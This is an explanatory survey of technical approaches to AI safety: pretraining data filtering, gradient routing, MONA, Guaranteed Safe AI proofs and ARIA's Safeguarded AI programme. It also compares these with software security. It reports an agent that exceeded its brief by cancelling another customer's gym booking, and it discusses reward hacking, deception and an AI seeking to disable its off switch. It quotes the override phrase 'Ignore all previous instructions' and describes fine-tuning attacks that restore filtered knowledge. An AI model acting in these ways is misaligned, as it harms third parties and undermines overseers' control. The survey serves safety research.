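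Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8% to 9% of the total.

The researchers evaluated the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself harmful. The standard test is a poor measure because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, while random guessing would get 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

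The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful text.

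O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and an attacker who can run it once can run it for longer. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing time, since creating the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000. Their results may also overstate how well the filter works, because its list of terms came from papers collected for the same project as the test. The filter therefore matches the test unusually well, and it could do worse on dangerous knowledge described in other words.

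Filtering failed most clearly when the researchers put the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions and gave the model each one with a paper abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models then answered well, because filtering had kept them from learning the facts in training but they could still read them in the prompt. An AI agent with a search tool could find such a paper itself. Circuit breaking reduced this problem, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

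Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for habits. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that the difference arises because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without having learned any particular fact.

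A finer filter might lose less useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. It reports a better trade-off between removing unwanted abilities and keeping useful ones. Filtering also became more effective as models grew, though the largest tested had only about 7 billion parameters. The classifier looks for tokens related to a dangerous subject, which aren't always the ones that give a model a dangerous ability.

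### Confining a capability to parts that can be deleted

Every filter misses some documents, and a model can learn from each one that gets through. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, therefore keep the unwanted text in the training data but control where the network stores what it learns. Their method builds on an earlier technique called gradient routing. In the main experiment they reserved a small part of each layer for biology, including 64 of its 4,096 hidden units. The training treats text in three ways:

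- Text labelled as biology changes only the reserved parameters.
- Some of the text labelled as other subjects passes through the network with the reserved parameters switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- All other text trains the whole network normally.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes what the network stored there.

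The method handles mislabelled text better than filtering does. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. When 144 million Spanish tokens had no label, the model kept only as much Spanish after the deletion as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, 0.7% as many. With a filter, the model would have learned from all 144 million. Less Spanish leaked through in larger models, but the models tested had only 8 million to 64 million parameters.

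They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, deleted its biology knowledge and measured how much fine-tuning would restore it:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (a method called RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
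| Reserved parameters | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). To restore the knowledge, an attacker therefore has to supply about two thirds as much biology as the model first saw, which suggests that the knowledge is gone. After unlearning, a tenth as much is enough, so much of the knowledge was probably still there. The reserved-parameter method was no harder to reverse than strict filtering, but it kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It needed 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

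These models are tiny, and the researchers measured how well they predicted biology text, not whether they could help anyone do harm. The researchers expect the method, like filtering, to be weak when a user supplies the information in the prompt.

One training run can also produce two models, one that has the capability, for trusted users, and one that lacks it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends this to several capabilities, each with its own removable module, so a developer can switch on a different set of modules for each group of users. This helps only while the developer controls the full model, because anyone who steals it gets every module.

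The same technique may also apply to reward hacking. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) freezes a trained model, adds small removable networks and directs unintended behaviour learned in reinforcement learning into one of them. The experiments use monitors that consistently miss some kinds of bad behaviour, which is a harder test than random labelling errors. The paper describes them as the largest gradient routing experiments so far, with reinforcement learning on models of up to 8 billion parameters. If the technique holds up, developers would need to detect only some of the hacks to delete others like them.

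### No incentive and no knowledge

Each of these methods excludes something exactly, but what it excludes is an influence on training and not a behaviour of the finished model:

| Method | What it excludes exactly | Evidence about the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| MONA | Credit for later rewards | Three small environments |
| Filtering (strictest version) | Documents with two or more listed terms | Tests and attacks on models with 6.9 billion parameters |
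| Reserved parameters | Direct changes to the other parameters from labelled text | Prediction tests on models with up to 254 million parameters |

MONA's exclusion is proved, and the other two follow from how the training program works, but everything in the right-hand column is measured. A parameterised query doesn't need this kind of measurement, because the database executes the structure the programmer fixed. For a trained model, someone still has to find out whether removing the influence removed the behaviour, and O'Brien and colleagues note that their attacks give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave.

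The two kinds of exclusion also fail in different ways. Ordinary reinforcement learning after MONA training brings back the incentive to cheat over several steps. A model trained without dangerous knowledge stays ignorant through a good deal of further training, but one document in the prompt can supply the missing knowledge.

Filtering also works poorly against reward hacking. A model that can write thorough tests can also write trivial ones, so filtering couldn't remove the ability to write trivial tests without removing the ability to write thorough ones. Even if a developer deleted every description of cheating from the training data, the model could still learn to cheat by trial and error during reinforcement learning, as the camera agent did without having read anything.

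## Guaranteed Safe AI and proofs about behaviour in the world

Developers who change a model's training still have to test what the finished model does. Some researchers would rather prove what it will do, and they want the proof to cover both the model's output and its effects in the world, such as whether a power cable overheats. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of proposals. The paper's seventeen authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

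Their case starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Even a long record without failures proves less than it seems to. The paper suggests that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing its first million without a failure, so reaching the usual 95% confidence would take about three million miles without one. The inference also fails if conditions change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

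Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to become safer the way bridges did. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe system needs three things besides the AI itself:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
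- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification within the world model.

A policy π gives the probability of each action, given what the system has observed and done so far. The world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that no cable overheats. The verifier computes or bounds ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

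The model returns a set of distributions because people are uncertain in two ways. Sometimes they know the odds, as with a die, and one distribution is enough. Under Knightian uncertainty, they have no sound way to assign odds, which may be true of how many of their neighbours will buy electric cars next year. The model can then return several distributions without weighting them, and the proof has to hold for every one.

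Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would give:

| Part | A weak version | The strongest version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | A complete statement of everything people want, in all contexts |
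| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

A single system can mix levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser models of the people around it. Only the top three of the eleven levels for the verifier count as strong guarantees.

### Scheduling a town's batteries

Suppose an AI system schedules the batteries of a small town. The batteries and the town's homes draw power through one cable, which overheats above 500 kilowatts (kW). Every half hour the AI proposes a charging rate, b, for the batteries. The forecast for the homes' demand, d, is 300 kW, and the engineers assume that the true figure lies within 60 kW of it.

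The world model consists of the load on the cable, d + b, and the range of d, from 240 to 360. The specification is that the load never exceeds 500. The verifier must therefore establish that

d + b ≤ 500 for every d from 240 to 360

The load rises with d, so testing its largest value is enough. The condition becomes 360 + b ≤ 500, or b ≤ 140.

Electricity is cheap one night, and the AI proposes charging the batteries at 180 kW. The expected load is 480 kW, but it could reach 540 kW, so the software cuts the charging rate to 140 kW. The AI can be a neural network of any size, badly trained or even hostile. The software checks the AI's output, so nobody has to prove anything about the network. The trusted base contains the cable's rating, the range of demand, the assumption that the batteries follow commands, and the few lines of code that make the comparison.

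Checking against the worst value in a range is a simple case of conservative over-approximation, in which the model allows for at least everything that can really happen. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, a research agenda from 2026, works through a similar hypothetical case, in which a grid operator asks an office building to reduce its demand by 120 kW for two hours on a summer afternoon. The building can do this by letting its rooms warm up, but they should normally stay between 21 and 26°C. A verifier checks the plan against the worst value in its declared margin, and only commands that pass can reach the equipment. Compliance with the building's carbon limit is only audited afterwards, because the carbon forecast is less certain than the thermal model.

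Power grids suit this method because much of the specification already exists. *Assured autonomy* (2025) points out that grid operators work under explicit limits on voltage and heat, and that reliability standards require the system to stay stable through defined kinds of failure.

*Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026) puts such a check into a simulated local grid with 33 connection points, where a language model sets policy for an energy market between neighbours. Before any power flows, software calculates whether every voltage would stay within 5% of normal and every line below its thermal limit. If not, it reduces all the proposed flows by the same factor, and by no more than necessary. The check guarantees that no violations occur, and violations appear when the researchers remove it and let the language model control the grid directly. But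 the simulation uses the same calculation to represent the grid, so it can't test what happens when that calculation is wrong about a real grid.

### What a wrong model does to the guarantee

A new charging station for electric cars could open in the town and push demand to 450 kW. The proof would still be valid, but the cable could overheat. Let M be the event that the world model is right. The total probability of an overload is

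P(overload) = P(overload | M) P(M) + P(overload | not M) P(not M)

P(M) and P(overload | not M) are both at most 1, which gives

P(overload) ≤ P(overload | M) + P(not M)

The total risk is thus at most the risk proved within the model plus the probability that the model is wrong. Suppose the first term is one in a million, and the engineers think there is a one in a hundred chance that the model is wrong. The bound is then 0.010001. A better proof that reduced the first term to one in a billion would barely lower the bound, to 0.010000001. Reducing the chance that the model is wrong to one in a thousand would make the bound almost ten times smaller.

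This is an upper limit because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an overload. If it did so one time in twenty, the risk would be about 1 in 2,000, which is still 500 times the proved figure.

Errors also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that provably meets its specification within the model then meets it in reality with probability at least

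(1 − ε)^n

A year has 17,520 half hours. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the whole year is 98%. If ε is one in ten thousand, it drops to 17%.

A capable AI system could make this worse. Suppose the AI compares 1,000 charging plans, and the model misjudges ten of them. A plan chosen at random has a 1% chance of being one of the ten. But if the error makes those plans look cheap, an AI searching for the cheapest certified plan will usually pick one of them. The relevant probability is therefore the chance that the model is wrong about the plan the AI chose, which can far exceed the model's average error rate. Dalrymple and colleagues make the related point that specifications may need to be highly accurate when the AI is good at optimising.

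Engineers can reduce the second term by widening the range of demand that the model allows for, but this leaves less capacity for the batteries. A margin of 100 kW leaves them 100 kW, and a margin of 200 kW leaves nothing. Engineers can also monitor the system while it runs. If a meter shows demand of 370 kW, the model has already failed, and the software can stop the batteries before the cable overheats. Monitoring works only if a sensor detects the error in time and stopping is safe. Switching off the controller of a moving car is not safe, so Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the whole system to a safe state.

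They also suggest certifying the AI for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again. A shorter period makes each proof easier. But a year of daily certificates has the same 17,520 chances of error as one certificate for the year, unless somebody corrects the model between certificates.

### Proofs down to the hardware, and an AI that only explains

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both helped write the 2024 paper, had made a stronger claim in the title of their 2023 paper, *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI*. AGI means AI with general abilities at least equal to a person's. The 2024 paper presents guaranteed safe AI as one part of a portfolio and accepts that other routes may exist.

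Tegmark and Omohundro also want the proofs to cover hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe the plan, engineers would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof from physics that it works as specified and reveals any tampering. They would then combine these into larger systems whose proofs rest on the proofs of the components. AI tools would replace some neural networks with ordinary, verifiable code by extracting the algorithms the networks had learned.

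The proposed products are fairly narrow. They include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a different approach, a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals in the world. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to estimate probabilities. Developers could use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for an agent. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and the software would block the action if that chance was too high.

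This guardrail gives an estimate instead of a proof, but the estimate can include doubt about the world model. Suppose it gives 99% weight to the theory that the town's demand stays in range, under which an overload has a one in a million chance. It gives the other 1% to the theory that new car chargers have arrived, under which the chance is 20%. The weighted average is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.002

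A limit of one in ten thousand would then block the action, even though it is safe under the most likely theory. The method still depends on the AI considering the right theory. If none of its theories includes chargers, the estimate goes back to one in a million.

Exact calculation over all theories is usually infeasible, so a neural network has to approximate it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximation to get closer to the exact answer with more computing power, but that alone doesn't establish how close a given network is.

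### Missing rules for biology and society

Andrew Dickson, a critic of provable safety, objects that biology and society have no complete set of rules from which anyone could prove such things. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as those symbols describe it correctly.

An engineer could prove that a DNA synthesiser never makes a sequence on a given list, much as the seL4 team proved properties of their kernel, because this is a property of the machine. But an attacker could then try an unlisted sequence that has the same effect. Proving that the synthesiser never makes anything that could cause a disease would rule this out, but it would require a model of how every possible molecule acts in a human body, which nobody has.

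A similar gap exists even when a program interacts only with other computers. Engineers can prove that a program never overflows its own memory, but to prove that its ordinary traffic never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server, they would need a model of every server it might contact.

Omohundro begins his reply to Dickson by arguing that the known fundamental laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that each engineering discipline has formal models and design rules backed by experiments. Several disciplines are now writing theirs in proof assistants such as Lean. But complete laws for particles don't provide a usable model of a cell. Engineers usually rely on separate approximations for each kind of problem and on measurements at the scale they care about. The joint paper partly concedes this, noting that even a perfect model of physics would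 not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics.

A better argument in the same reply is that engineers can restrict themselves to designs whose safety they can prove, as Rust's designers did for memory safety, rather than having to verify whatever already exists. Omohundro later adds that an untrusted AI could supply designs along with proofs for trusted software to check.

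His aim is also narrower than the title of the 2023 paper suggests. When a reader asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he replied that he was focused on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. He accepts that an AI system that hid outside this infrastructure and built its own could be a huge problem.

### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic researcher whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for his comments, objects that the proposal moves the hard problem into the world model and the specification. Even if the proof is flawless, people still have to decide whether the model and the specification are right.

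Moving a problem helps if it makes the problem smaller. In the battery example, people have to check a cable rating and a range of demand instead of a neural network, which is much easier. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice is harder to handle this way, because its specification has to define harm and its world model has to predict what people do with the advice.

The joint paper includes a possible definition of harm. Each outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility, the level people could normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and another action would have led to a better one. Suppose the AI leaves a clinic's battery almost empty before a power cut. The outcome has a utility of 0.4, the default is 0.7, and a full battery would have given 0.9. By this definition the AI caused harm, but if the default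 were 0.3, the same decision would be harmless. Someone has to choose these numbers for every situation the system might face, and Dalrymple and colleagues call applying the definition in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

For human behaviour, they suggest that the model should allow a set of possible responses instead of predicting one. This is the same over-approximation as the range of demand, and it has the same drawback. Some of the things a person might do after reading a chatbot's answer are harmful, so a verifier that considered every possibility would approve almost no answers. Over-approximation works for the cable because the range of demand is narrow and not charging is a safe default.

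Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general replies. The first is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Outsiders and regulators can then dispute them, which they can't do with assumptions hidden in training data. That is an advantage, although an explicit assumption can still be false.

The second argument is that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing because the AI's own model may consist of billions of parameters that nobody can inspect, but a verifier needs a model that people have good reason to trust.

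### ARIA's change of direction

David Dalrymple was able to try these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in fields such as energy while a "gatekeeper" released only actions with a mathematical guarantee. ARIA hoped the demonstrations would help build a consensus that powerful AI should always work behind one.

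Nine British teams were to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of their projects, the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, resembled the battery example. It ran from February 2025 to May 2026 and aimed to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries with AI systems that learn by trial and error. According to its public description, the lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting such systems. The project planned test problems and a software platform that could later use ARIA's gatekeeper, but the description gives no results.

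Then AI progressed faster than ARIA had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he cancelled a planned competition to develop specialised AI for the programme. He expected general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway, and thought he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the competition's £18 million to mathematical tools.

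The programme also cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems such as grids. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that events had disproved the assumption that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from the systems behind it, so it does little good if anyone can obtain a similar system without one. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient.

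ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, now puts cybersecurity first. It aims to eliminate whole classes of exploitable errors instead of patching them one at a time. It argues that attacks made purely by sending data to a machine have a limited range, which engineers can in principle describe completely. The call excludes deception of staff, faulty configuration, compromised suppliers and physical leaks. It estimates that purely data-based attacks account for 30% to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks.

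This makes the world model much easier to write, because it describes processors and programs instead of people and weather. By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects with £22 million, on targets that ranged from containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The call asks teams to work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, then an independent team that has seen all their work attacks it for a week, and they spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA wants the attacks because a specification can be incomplete and the assumptions behind a proof can fail.

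The call cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications as evidence that AI can do much of the work. General language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44% in a verified form of Rust and 27% in Lean. The models received the specifications, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether they can write good ones.

A proof checker could also improve how developers train such models. Dalrymple points out that a model would find it much harder to hack a reward for valid proofs than a reward for passing tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The model could still cheat if it also wrote the specification, for example by proving something trivial. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the proofs, people's trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme develops ways for people to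 examine them.

The theory is unfinished as well. In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed 22 projects on mathematical languages for world models, specifications and proofs, 15 of them still active. Work on physical systems has produced fewer measurable results. A team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes, but ARIA's account gives no figures for safety or cost. The programme's strongest evidence from a real vehicle is still the helicopter trial of seL4, which took place years before the programme began.

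### Proofs about the network itself

The battery check examines each action instead of the neural network. But a series of actions that each pass the check can still make a grid oscillate, so engineers may need a proof about how the controller behaves over time.

One method uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that shrinks at every step. Suppose the voltage is off by x and a controller reduces the error to 0.8x at each step. Let V(x) = x². The next value is (0.8x)² = 0.64x², which is smaller than x² unless x is already zero. V therefore keeps falling and the voltage settles whatever the initial error, so there is no need to simulate the grid from every starting point.

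If the controller is a neural network f, the corresponding condition is

V(f(x)) < V(x) for every nonzero x in the permitted range

A second neural network can search for a suitable V, and a separate program then checks the condition. Ammann calls this a promising alternative when a direct proof is out of reach. She thinks that may be true of a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable.

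A network's size is a poor guide to how much anyone has proved about it. Hu and colleagues certified image classifiers from a family with up to two billion parameters, but only against tiny changes to a picture. In *Reluplex* (2017), an early success with a more useful property, Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined much smaller networks that advise aircraft how to avoid each other, each with 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters. They proved for most of these networks that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises that no manoeuvre is needed.

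Even that result concerns the network's advice, not the aircraft's path. Proving that two aircraft never collide would also require a model of how they fly and how their pilots respond. For large controllers, Ammann describes combining the neural network with a monitor and a simpler backup controller that takes over when necessary. The proof then covers the combination, so engineers don't need a separate proof that the network is always right.

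## Does misalignment divide into classes that design can remove?

Katz and colleagues could prove something useful about their aircraft networks because they could state exactly which advice would be wrong. Developers can't yet be that exact about most of the behaviour they worry about in AI systems. The table compares the cases on the same four questions.

| Case | Can anyone define the flaw? | Does anything exclude it for every input? | What do people have to trust? | Costs and exceptions |
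|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection: parameterised queries | Yes, input that changes a query's structure | Yes | Database engine and its library | Almost free in new code; table and column names need other handling |
| Memory flaws: Rust | Yes, access the program isn't entitled to | Yes, outside `unsafe` blocks | Compiler, `unsafe` blocks, C libraries | Rejects some correct programs; old code remains |
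| Kernel flaws: seL4 | Yes, any departure from the specification | Yes, by proof | Model of the hardware, unproved code, proof checker | Several times the cost of ordinary engineering; timing leaks remain |
| Product flaws: secure-by-design policy | Yes, for the classes it names | No, it asks firms to use methods that do | Firms' own statements | Mostly voluntary |
| Prompt injection: checks around the agent | Not the injected text, but forbidden actions, yes | Only the forbidden actions | Labels, rules and the checking software | Fewer completed tasks; false text gets through |
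| Adversarial examples: smoothing | Yes, for small changes | Yes, within a radius, apart from a small sampling risk | Sampling code | Slower and less accurate; larger changes remain |
| Reward hacking: MONA | Only relative to a true reward that nobody can write down | Only one incentive in training | Overseer | Single-step hacks remain |
| Dangerous knowledge: filtering | Roughly, by listed terms | Only the matching documents | Filter | A prompt can supply the knowledge |
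| Harm in the world: Guaranteed Safe AI | For a cable, yes; for harm in general, no | Yes, within the world model | World model and specification | Suits narrow tasks |

SQL injection and memory flaws depend on properties a machine can compute, such as the structure of a query or the bounds of an array. In the AI cases, the exact guarantee usually covers something related to the failure people care about, such as a tool call, a training incentive or a document, rather than the failure itself. Either researchers haven't yet found the right classes of AI failure, or most of these failures don't form classes that engineers can remove by design.

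### The case for looking for classes

Security engineers didn't start with well-understood classes either. *Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who has tested and defended software since 2000, describes an organisation that had the same flaw, cross-site scripting, every year. This flaw lets text typed by one visitor run as code in another's browser. Each year the organisation added a filter for the latest attack, and the next year a slightly different attack got through. The remedy is to encode the text when the site sends it out, so browsers display it instead of running it. According to the essay, the industry needed a great many examples before it understood this.

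The essay's author later looked for ways to make whole classes of web flaw impossible to introduce, and found practical ones for roughly 80% of web application vulnerabilities. He doubts that alignment researchers will do as well. They may not see many real examples of each failure, and his solutions often took powerful functions away from programmers, which few AI researchers would accept.

Williams-King and colleagues think that language models are still at the filtering stage. The phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the developer's instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. They trace such attacks, like memory attacks, to the lack of a firm boundary between data and commands. Attacks on language models also take much less effort to create than defences. Williams-King and colleagues conclude that developers should change the kind of system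 they build instead of answering each attack.

Programmers who write about alignment also distinguish between closing entry points and limiting how far damage spreads. Rust closes entry points, whereas address randomisation and guard pages limit the spread. An attacker who corrupts one pointer can often use it to corrupt others. If each corruption leads on average to r more, and r is below 1, the expected total is

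1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

That gives 2 corruptions for r = 0.5 and 10 for r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and the attacker can end up controlling the whole program. An AI agent with one stolen password may likewise use it to get others. But nobody knows how to measure r for an AI system, so developers can't tell whether a safeguard has brought it below 1.

In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for preventing failures at their source. His main example is a password file. A nervous engineer might encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere on the computer. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it do that. A better engineer stores only a one-way hash of each password,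 a scrambled version that nobody can practically reverse. At each login, the computer scrambles what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. The design no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

Yudkowsky applies this to AI, arguing that a system should never run a search that would hurt people if it succeeded. If an AI looks for ways to disable its off switch and finds none, its developers are safe only until it finds one. He would therefore want a system that doesn't look. He also prefers lists of permitted actions to lists of forbidden ones, because with a permitted list, a newly discovered ability stays off until someone approves it.

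Developers can adopt lists of permitted actions today, as Progent does for tool calls. The advice about searches is harder to follow. An engineer can delete the code that recovers passwords, but nobody wrote code for a language model to search for ways around an off switch, so there is none to delete.

### Failures grouped by symptom

The flaws in a vulnerability class share a cause, but people mostly group AI failures by behavior. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studies ten such failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy. It defines sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. A chatbot might do this because human raters rewarded agreement, because it doesn't know the answer, or because it treats the user's opinion as evidence. A single design change is unlikely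 to remove all of these causes.

Chen and colleagues define deception as a model under pressure stating something it privately knows to be false. A checker applying this definition would have to establish what the model knows. The checker could ask the same question without the pressure and compare the answers, but a model that lied both times would pass. A wrong goal is even harder to detect, because a model can behave well for the wrong reason in every situation testers try.

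A trained model also has no obvious place to enforce a rule. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, point out that developers train a model to refuse harmful requests without controlling how it represents refusal internally. In the models they studied, disabling one internal feature often stopped the refusals, and a variety of jailbreaks weakened that feature. Their training method makes a model learn several independent ways to refuse. It reduced the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak to 1.6%. This is a large improvement, but it comes from training and testing, so it doesn't rule out the remaining attacks.

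The answer changes if developers group failures by how they cause harm. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian man who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on a gym class waiting list. The agent found that the booking service didn't check who owned a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the list. The man hadn't asked for this and told the agent to undo it, but the agent couldn't restore the reservation.

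The service has the same class of flaw as the website that lets a visitor change the account number in a request. If the service checked ownership, no agent could cancel another customer's place through it, whatever the agent was trying to do. But the check wouldn't make the agent more considerate, and the agent might still achieve its goal by sending the other customer a misleading message.

Lu and Bengio sort the failures in several incidents from 2026 into failures of the surrounding system, such as weak passwords and missing permission checks, and failures of the model, such as reward hacking and deception. Engineers know how to design out the system failures, but nobody has a comparable remedy for the model failures. For now, it is therefore more useful to classify misalignment by the route a model takes, such as a weak password, than by why the model misbehaves.

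### Is machine learning enough like security?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejects the comparison with security in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argues that machine learning, like most fields, is unlike computer security, and that people don't bring a security mindset to most of what they do, such as raising children. Parents shape a mind that they can't inspect or specify, and most children turn out reasonably well without anyone proving anything about them.

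The analogy with children fails when someone is attacking the system. An attacker who has a language model's parameters can copy the model, try a million sentences on the copies and publish the one that works, which nobody can do with a child. Security is therefore the right comparison for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Pope's objection is more convincing for failures that don't involve an attacker. Yudkowsky replies that any process that selects for strange behaviour can cause the same trouble as an attacker. He imagines a program with about 10^2,400 possible one-kilobyte inputs, 10^100 of which make it misbehave. Random inputs would never hit one of these, but a search might. Training is also a search, and it found reward hacks for the camera agent without an attacker because the hacks scored well. Where nothing selects for failure, as with a chatbot's occasional slip in arithmetic,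 ordinary testing gives a much better estimate of how often the failure will happen.

### The claim that alignment can't be guaranteed

Großmann (November 2026) makes a broader criticism in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*. He argues that alignment has no clear definition, that developers can't guarantee it even if they choose a definition, and that guaranteeing it for each system still wouldn't protect society.

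On the definition, he points out that people's values conflict and change, and that AI systems may themselves change them. Judging a system by its results doesn't help much. If an AI system had invented the transformer in 2000, its developers would have called that aligned behaviour. But if transformers later caused great harm, the system would count as misaligned under a definition based on results.

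This is a good objection to a single definition of alignment, but narrower failures can be easier to define. For example, we can define "the agent sends email to an address the user didn't supply" without a theory of human values. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Rust's designers did no more than this for memory.

He also argues that rare failures add up. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it ten million times a day, it fails about ten times a day. That is a reason to exclude failures by design where possible, since an excluded failure won't occur however often people use the system.

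His last argument is that alignment doesn't compose, because a group of well-behaved systems can behave badly together. In one of the experiments he cites, groups of AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethical criteria. Some properties do compose. Rust's compiler can check functions separately because each one declares what it needs from its callers. CaMeL's protection of three agents didn't compose at first, but the agents resisted every attack in the tests once their messages kept data and instructions apart. So designers can sometimes make a property compose by controlling what passes between the parts, but nobody knows how to do this for good conduct in general.

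### Which systems a verifier can check

The most sweeping arguments against guarantees come from the theory of computation. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, assume that someone has already written a judge J, a program that accepts or rejects any output. They then show that no program can decide, for every possible AI system, whether all its outputs will pass:

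1. Suppose a verifier V could read the code of any AI system and always answer this question correctly.
2. Someone could then build a system M that contains a copy of V and runs it on M's own code.
3. If V answers "aligned", M produces an output that J rejects. If V answers "misaligned", M produces only outputs that J accepts.
4. V is wrong in both cases, so no such verifier exists.

The proof is sound, but it requires V to decide every case, including a system built to defeat it. A developer can instead reject any system the verifier can't approve. Rust's compiler does this for memory safety, which is also undecidable for arbitrary programs. Melo and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend building AI systems from parts and operations already proved safe.

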